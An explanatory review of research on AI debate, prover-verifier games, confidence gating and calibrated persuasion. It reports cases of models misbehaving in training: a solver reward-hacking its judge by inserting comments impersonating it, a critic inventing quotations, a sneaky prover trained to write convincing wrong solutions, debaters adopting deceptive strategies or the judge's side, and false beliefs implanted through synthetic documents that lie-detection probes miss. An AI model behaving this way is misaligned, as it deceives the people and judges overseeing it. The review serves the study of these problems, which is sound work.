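Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges couldn't. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer out of two.

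| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Because consultants defended the right and wrong answers equally often, 54% accuracy means the model judges accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. In debate, this helped the side with the right answer more, so judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result was the first good evidence that developers might not have to choose between a persuasive model and a truthful outcome.

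*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended the result from selecting arguments to training the debaters, again with the story hidden from the judge. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues compared debate strategies selected for winning with strategies selected for leading the judge to the right answer. Those selected for winning did as well or better on new questions, even though they were selected without information about which answers were right. In one run, however, deceptive strategies overtook reasoned argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection.

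All three studies hid the story from the judge. Debate looks useful in this setup because a judge who can't read the source benefits from hearing two debaters quote from it, but that reason may not apply elsewhere. Khan and colleagues also used software that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story, and told judges to trust no others. This kept debaters from passing off invented quotations as verified, though they could still choose misleading passages.

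### People judging disputed claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a contested subject, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers. One claim compared homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant and could cite reference sources.

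| What judges heard | Right before | Right after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| Consultant arguing for the truth | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 |
| Consultant arguing for the falsehood | 60.9% | 37.4% | −23.5 |

The last two rows combine the published figures for judges who agreed with the consultant beforehand and those who didn't. When GPT-4o argued alone, its truth advantage was −1.5 points, which is effectively zero and close to the results for single persuaders in the quiz and in most of the conspiracy experiments. Consultancy lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges' final answers correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy.

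Debate also left people with more appropriate levels of confidence than consultancy did. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

Debate mostly kept judges from abandoning right answers and did less to correct wrong ones. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. This is partly because one debater always defends the answer the judge started with. Judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer corrected it after 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy was only 4.7 points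 and not statistically significant.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

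The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the 9-point gap between their final accuracies could easily be due to chance. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the COVID-19 study is stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy.

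Judges' biases can undo the benefit of debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric exploiting those biases moves verdicts toward whichever side uses it.

### AI models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge will usually be another model. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance.

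Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which is free to agree, assesses it. A weaker judge sees the problem and the whole exchange, then decides whether the solution is right. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

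The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the rest of the evidence on persuasion, where the truth had little advantage when listeners couldn't or didn't check a claim.

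Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of rebuttal changed very few verdicts, so a single critique may be enough to judge one answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward). A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini judge, which never saw the correct answers, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, whose reward was $1-r$.

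Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or declared the problem flawed. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the 2-point higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

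The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for attacking every solution, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems. With no limit on length, it soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver, and the judge often believed them. The researchers then let the solver reply. It used part of its reply to accuse the critic in capital letters, but the judge became more accurate again.

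Debate can therefore improve the answers without making both debaters honest. In the 2018 proposal, both models could give the same answer, so neither had to defend a falsehood. A critic who wins only when the solution is rejected has to mislead the judge whenever the solution is right. (Some designs avoid this by letting debaters argue for what they believe.)

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, a reward much like the truth-signed one described earlier. The critic learned only slowly. The same model learned to be accurate when they trained it to give the verdict itself, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge.

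### Training the listener as well

The judge in those experiments never learned from being fooled. A prover–verifier game trains the judge, called the verifier, alongside the prover, the model that tries to convince it.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover always argued that it did. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

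An ideal verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. In the notation used for the paid quiz, such a verifier would be a listener with $p_T = 1$ and $p_F = 0$.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. One prover model played two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so. The total reward was

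$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v_h, q_h)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v_s, q_s)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's score for a solution, and the subscripts stand for the helpful and sneaky roles. The role-alignment term $q$ is 1 if the solution matches the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, $r$ should be higher for any solution that matches its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that match, higher for those the verifier scores as more convincing.

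The version that worked best in practice compared each score with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If the difference $v'$ was positive, the reward was $(2q-1)\,v'$, and otherwise it was −1. For the helpful prover, $(2q-1)\,v'$ is a truth-signed reward, and for the sneaky prover it is the same reward with the sign reversed. One model learns both skills and the prompt selects between them, so the method includes the reversible switch discussed earlier.

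In each round of training, a new verifier learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all earlier provers, and then the prover trained against it. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The method worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or about 10,000 times smaller.

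Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. Over the rounds of training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, though the sneaky result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Unlike the verifier, these people had not practised against the sneaky prover. Because the training made dishonest solutions harder for them to catch, its benefit depends on releasing the model only in its helpful role.

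Ordinary training on correct answers produced the most accurate model, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The researchers call the accuracy lost in making solutions easy to check a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy in the 2024 experiment at about 60% for the model from the game and 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

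Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The solver alone got 57.0% of test problems right, the solver and translator together got 56.9%, and a model from the ordinary prover–verifier game got 22.3%. The last figure may exaggerate the loss, because that model had no room to reason before writing its proof. The experiment used small, old models and no human checkers, so it shows that translation can preserve accuracy but not that people find the translations easier to judge.

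### Open disputes and single chatbots

Debate moves a disagreement toward something the judge can check, so it needs such a thing to exist. A solution to a mathematics problem contains everything the judge needs to find the error, but many factual disputes depend on evidence outside the debate. If one debater cites a trial in which a vaccine caused harm and the other says that the trial never took place, a judge who can't look it up learns little from either. Irving and colleagues made the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

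Another problem with prover–verifier games is that they need correct answers for training. Debate needs only the judge's verdict, but that verdict is less reliable on open questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones in subjective areas. Letting judges open the sources debaters cite might help, as verified quotations did in the reading experiments.

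Unlike fact-checking, debate lets an opponent answer paltering by supplying the missing context. No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate reduces the effect of paltering.

A person using an ordinary chatbot is in the consultancy setting, where one model makes the case and the user has to think of the objections. Debate during training could still help, since Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the solver's solutions without counting the critic's contribution. But they tested only mathematics and did not measure whether the trained model persuaded people of truths more than of falsehoods.

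A developer could also show users a second model's critique of each important answer, but this might not be worthwhile if the first model is usually right. In the COVID-19 study, 70% of judges had the right answer after a debate, compared with 84% after hearing a consultant argue for the truth. If people respond similarly elsewhere, a lone chatbot that takes the true side more than about 70% of the time would leave them better informed than a debate. A critic would help most when the chatbot is often wrong or has been told which side to argue, but an operator who wants to mislead people has no reason to provide one.

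## Making persuasive effort depend on the model's own confidence

With a confidence gate, software estimates how confident a chatbot is in a claim before the chatbot argues for it, and the chatbot argues at full strength only if that confidence is high. The gate requires neither an opposing model nor correct answers while the chatbot is in use.

### A rule with two thresholds

Let $c$ be the model's credence in the claim that a user wants it to argue for. A simple gate could work like this:

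- If $c$ is above 0.9, the model makes the strongest case it can.
- If $c$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, it presents the evidence on both sides.
- If $c$ is below 0.1, it declines to argue for the claim.

Making persuasive effort depend on the model's confidence works only as well as that confidence tracks the truth. If the model argues at full effort for claims it rates above 90% likely to be true, but only 85% of those claims are true, 15% of the claims it promotes at full effort are false.

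A higher threshold reduces that share, but the model then argues for fewer true claims as well. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 requests, half of them for true claims. In this example, a full argument moves listeners by 10 points, and the other responses don't move them.

| Model argues fully above | Claims argued fully | Share of those that are false | Truth advantage (points) | Effect for truths ÷ effect for falsehoods |
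|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 600 | 25% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 400 | 15% | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 98% | 150 | 6% | 2.6 | 15.7 |

The strictest gate has the best ratio and the smallest truth advantage, so the right threshold depends on how bad it is to mislead someone. Suppose that moving a listener toward a falsehood does $k$ times as much harm as an equal move toward a truth does good. A full argument for a claim with probability $p$ of being true is then worthwhile when

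$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A threshold of 90% fits a developer who thinks misleading people is nine times as bad as convincing them of a true claim is good. But $p$ has to be the actual fraction of claims that are true, which may differ from the model's confidence. In the invented case, only about 80% of the claims rated between 90% and 98% are true, so this developer should exclude them. The developer needs a test set with known answers to find this out, so the gate still depends on labels, but only during setup.

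The gate's performance also depends on how many requests are for false claims. At the 90% threshold, it lets through 68% of true claims and 12% of false ones. If 80% of requests were for false claims and those rates stayed the same, 41% of the full-effort arguments would be for false claims. A gate tested on balanced quiz questions could therefore do much worse on a site where people mostly discuss conspiracy theories.

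Raising the threshold doesn't always improve accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of model votes to predict the winners of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. Acting only on clear majorities cut coverage to 49% of cases and raised agreement with the real results from 0.14 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stricter thresholds cut coverage to 38% and then 25% with no clear further gain in agreement.

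### Ways to read a model's credence

The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability. Another is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A developer with access to the model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether a statement is true or an answer is reliable.

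Some models state much more accurate probabilities than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.188 expected from guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, so even two models from the same company and generation can need very different rules for tying persuasive effort to confidence.

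A model can also be well calibrated in one field and overconfident in another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the same model on questions about financial documents. When it gave a confidence of 90 or more, its answers were right only 81–83% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the figure was 89–95%.

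These results are close to the 85% in the example above. But when GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a gate set at 90% would have let every answer through, including the 17% that were marked wrong. The grading software had marked some correct answers as wrong, so the model was probably less overconfident than this suggests, but Sánchez found that many confident errors remained under every scoring method.

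Newer models still differ widely in how often they are confidently wrong. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared all three methods on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen models and adjusting each signal to match past accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

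| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across 10 answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was the least useful for a gate. After the adjustment, it stayed near the models' average accuracy, and in nine of ten groups of questions it never went above 50%, so a gate set at 90% would never have opened for those groups. Without the adjustment, the gate would usually have been open, since 87% of responses were 90 or higher when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100. Stated confidence also depended heavily on the form of the question. Confidence given as a number, as a verbal label, and as a choice between answering and passing hardly correlated with each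 other (−0.07 to 0.25).

Agreement across answers had the best resolution and the best Brier score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method takes more computation than producing the answer itself. But ten short verdicts on a claim would add little to the computation needed for a long persuasive conversation. A more serious weakness is that a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer ten times.

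### Disputed claims

Tying persuasive effort to the model's confidence matters most for claims that people disagree about, but there is the least evidence about calibration on those claims. Researchers can measure calibration only where they know the answers, so they can't test it directly on unresolved disputes.

When a model makes a forecast, nobody knows the answer yet, and the model's stated confidence can be too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a small forecasting model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe had about half the calibration error of the stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093), but it was no better at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. A developer could therefore tie persuasive effort to confidence about as well without a probe, by adjusting the stated probabilities to match past results.

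Fact-checking tests are another partial substitute. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was systematically too high. On a set of scientific claims, combining the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. The improvement is large, but a 13-point error is still too much for a gate that has to distinguish 90% confidence from 80%.

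### When the model is playing an advocate

A model's stated confidence may be misleading once it has a side to argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. Average confidence rose from 73% to 83% over the debate, and in 61.7% of debates both sides ended above 75%. The models were rating their chance of winning rather than the truth of a claim, but *CRAwDAD* (2025) found something similar on reasoning questions, where models that defended an answer against criticism did not become less confident in it.

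Probes can fail as well. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for factuality on Google's Gemma 3, then gave the model a script in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. On questions about consciousness, the probe's reading flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A similar reversal happened in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, but readings for general science facts hardly changed in either conversation.

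*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a much smaller shift. When prompted to play historical figures such as Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B asserted outdated beliefs, but a truth probe's readings changed little. The two studies used different models, probes and conversations, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

One likely cause of failure is that a probe has learned to detect something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther, then tested existing probes on true and false answers placed after the same character prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, one probe's score on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the true answers also came after the character prompt. Further tests showed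 that many of the probes tracked whether an answer obeyed instructions. A gate that relied on such a probe would fail when the model was told to argue for a falsehood, because the instruction would make the falsehood look true.

The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included orders to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.98 on the same test, so the information can survive role-play. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also found that the model's middle layers may still encode the truth when a reading fails. But a gate also needs the probe to be well calibrated, which good separation of true and false claims doesn't guarantee.

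A simpler solution is to measure confidence outside the role, by giving only the claim to a fresh copy of the model. This should help, as it did in the Old Bailey games, where models recognised fabrications better from outside the trial. The copy would have to check new claims as they came up in the conversation. It would also miss any good evidence the user had supplied, unless the software passed that evidence on without the instructions to argue.

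### Whether models already argue better for what they believe

If models were naturally more persuasive when arguing for the side they favour, their persuasiveness would already depend to a small degree on their own confidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

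The researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, 300 questions five times each and took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

Before a debate, the researchers described the judge to one model as someone likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose which side to defend. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. The researchers had instructed the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective.

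All four models won more often when they argued for their own view, both in debates and alone. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it usually preferred those against the model's view. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt the comparison applies to AI.

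The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. The judge chose the same side of a given question in 78–86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' moral views, which is plausible for models with similar training, the debaters would win more often when defending views they held, without arguing any better. That would also explain how the losing side could have the better arguments.

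This is weak evidence for a natural gate, because the study had no human judges and its questions had no true answers. GPT-4o also shifted people's belief in conspiracy theories about equally in either direction when its instructions let it invent evidence, although it presumably disbelieved most of the theories. The models' readiness to adopt the judge's side is another problem, because a natural gate fails if the model drops its own view to please the listener.

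### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a gate still lets the model argue at full strength when it is confident but wrong. The gate may even make these errors more harmful. If users learn that a chatbot argues hard only when it has good reason, they will trust it more when it is wrong, as participants did with previously reliable advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Many confident errors will come from the training data. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that several methods of reading confidence were poor at separating true claims from false ones in languages with little training text. A gate could therefore work well in English and badly in those languages. Asking models from other companies would help less than it seems, since Sánchez found that six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions.

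Users can also get around the gate by rephrasing. A model may give "this vaccine causes infertility" a credence of 1% but "some doctors have raised concerns about this vaccine and fertility" a credence of 99%. If it argues as persuasively as it can for the weaker claim, many listeners will infer the stronger one. To prevent this, the gate has to check both the sentence the user typed and the conclusion a listener is likely to draw from the argument.

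A user could instead argue with the model until its credence changes. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that counter-claims shifted four models' positions on overstated claims, and that when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone increased the shift. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o's average confidence was 91.5 after wrong decisions and 92.0 after correct ones, so a gate based on its confidence after the conversation would have missed the errors. Measuring the credence in a fresh copy of the model would protect against this too.

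Tying persuasive effort to the model's confidence would not protect against the developer, who can change what every copy believes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training models on synthetic documents. The method worked best when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the false fact directly, while their apparent credibility mattered less. A model that believed an implanted falsehood would be allowed to argue persuasively for it, and could still pass an honesty test such as MASK because its statements would match its beliefs. Outsiders could catch this only by checking the model's beliefs against the facts.

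## Training models to leave people with calibrated beliefs

A confidence gate chooses between a few levels of effort. A developer could instead train the model to leave listeners about as sure of a claim as the evidence warrants. If the claim has a 70% chance of being true, they should end up about 70% sure of it. This goal differs from that of the truth-signed reward, which rewards the model for moving listeners toward the truth.

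### Why rewarding movement overshoots

For a claim that is true with probability $p$, the truth-signed reward is the belief shift $b_1-b_0$ with probability $p$ and its negative otherwise. Its expected value is therefore

$$p(b_1-b_0) - (1-p)(b_1-b_0) = (2p-1)(b_1-b_0)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this keeps rising with $b_1$, so the model should push just as far at $p=0.51$ as at $p=0.99$.

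A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used one, the Brier score, to grade models' stated confidence, but it can grade a listener's belief $b$ in the same way. The loss is $(1-b)^2$ if the claim is true and $b^2$ if it is false, which gives an expected loss of

$$p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2 = (b-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the listener, and the squared term is zero only when $b=p$. The table compares the two rules for a claim with $p=0.7$ and a listener who starts at 0.5.

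| Belief after the conversation | Expected truth-signed reward | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, making this listener certain is worse than saying nothing. If the listener had started at 0.9, the model would earn a reward for lowering their belief to 0.7, even though the claim is probably true.

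The Brier score also rewards a model most for helping people who are badly wrong. If a claim is true, raising someone's belief from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the loss by 0.15, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it by 0.03. The truth-signed reward is 0.1 in both cases.

The model never has to state $p$. Training compares listeners' beliefs with the actual answers, so if claims that the model presents as 90% likely are true only 80% of the time, it gets a higher reward by presenting them less confidently.

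Other proper scoring rules also give the best expected score to honest probabilities, but they punish mistakes differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them as training rewards, using the same model, data and number of steps, and the resulting forecasters behaved differently.

### Why score the listener

Scoring the model's own stated confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does, would be simpler, but a model can be well calibrated internally and still mislead people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 100 trivia questions without expressing doubt and gets 30 wrong. Its internal confidence may be perfectly accurate, but users who believe its answers will be wrong 30% of the time.

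*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the gap between models' accuracy and people's estimates of it. The 301 participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged accuracy better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which contained useful information about reliability that the models' ordinary explanations left out.

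### Linguistic calibration

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned the scoring of readers into a training method. Earlier researchers had called a model linguistically calibrated if the confidence it expressed in a claim matched its chance of being right. Band and colleagues define the term by the effect on the reader: a model is linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. Their training works like this:

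1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about…".
2. Have the model write the paragraph.
3. Show a reader the paragraph and the original question, and ask for the probability of each possible answer.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. It penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does, because the model's reward is minus infinity when a reader assigns zero probability to the correct answer.

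A model that never expresses doubt can't learn much from this reward, so the researchers first taught it to hedge. They had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write several paragraphs for each request. A larger model merged these into one, stating a claim more confidently when more of the paragraphs contained it. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

For the reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues built a surrogate reader from two small models. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability. The researchers added a penalty when the probabilities didn't add up to one. Without it, the model being trained could have earned a high reward by getting the surrogate to give high probabilities to several incompatible answers.

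They then tested the result on people, who had to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for including the right answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitating paragraphs with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| The same, then rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The error in the first row is almost exactly the share of answers that readers got wrong, as it would be if they believed every paragraph completely. The instruction to ignore their own knowledge probably encouraged this. Ordinary readers would have some doubts, so they may benefit less.

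Over four-fifths of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added a smaller gain. With human readers, this gain was only slightly larger than its margin of error, but it was clear in larger tests with simulated readers. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit just by teaching a model to say how sure it is.

The habit carried over to biographies, which the model had not practised. Claim by claim, calibration error was 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the model rewarded only for right answers. The hedges were sometimes wrong themselves. In one biography, the model was unsure whether the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. (Byrne is South African.)

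Good calibration doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. With simulated readers, the trained Llama had half the calibration error of GPT-4 (0.11 against 0.22), but readers got 65% of the answers right with Llama and 78% with GPT-4. A model that is right 65% of the time could attach "65% confident" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) describes a well-calibrated case where cutting errors from 25% to 5% would mean discarding over half the valid answers. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones, which makes them a better training target than calibration error.

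### Training for acceptance or rejection

*LACIE*, described earlier, uses a cruder version of the same idea. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. They then paired responses to the same question and trained the model to prefer the one with the better outcome. Having a right answer accepted and having a wrong answer rejected tied for the best outcome, followed by having a right answer rejected, then having a wrong answer accepted.

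This ranking isn't a proper scoring rule. The listener's verdict is yes or no, so training doesn't reward the model for leaving someone 70% sure instead of 95% sure. But the method also accounts for signals of confidence that a percentage doesn't capture. The trained model gave more detail and used a more authoritative tone when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. It also learned to decline hard questions. One version of Mistral-7B went from declining under 1% of questions to declining 25%, although no training example demonstrated this.

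### Rewriting answers with better hedges

Both of these methods retrain the model, whereas *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. The method estimates how confident the model is and corrects the estimate using the model's past accuracy. It then searches a list for hedging phrases that readers would take to express about that much confidence, and another model rewrites the answer to include them.

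The method treats the meaning of a phrase as a spread of probabilities, because readers interpret the same phrase differently. Two phrases might both average 60%, but readers might agree closely on one and disagree widely on the other. The method tries to match the spread as well as the average.

In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, the rewriting cut calibration error by up to 58%. A second measure, how much readers would have to change their minds on learning the truth, fell by up to 66%. Telling a model to hedge worked less well. The best confidence estimates came from agreement among 20 answers to the same question, though generating that many answers takes a lot of compute.

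Three small language models served as the readers in these tests. The researchers compared the models' judgments with human ratings of similar language, but didn't give the rewritten answers to people. They also measured how confident an answer sounds, and a person may understand a hedge without adopting the belief it expresses.

### Calibration after a conversation

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on how well calibrated people are after talking with it. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some evidence of what happens without such training. Participants talked with a model about a question they felt unsure about, and the model always argued against their answer. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

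On that scale, zero means a pure guess, so 76% corresponds to a probability of about 88%. If everyone had held the average belief, their Brier loss would have risen from about 0.26 to 0.42. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. The model was instructed to persuade and argued for a falsehood half of the time, so an ordinary chatbot should do less damage.

Explanations can inflate confidence even when they aren't meant to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw an AI's answer. Adding its explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

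### Readers who disagree about "possible"

Words such as "probably" have no fixed numerical meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and that they read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that 19 language models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. A model trained on readers simulated by language models could therefore learn to say "possible" when a claim has an even chance of being true, and leave people thinking the claim is probably false.

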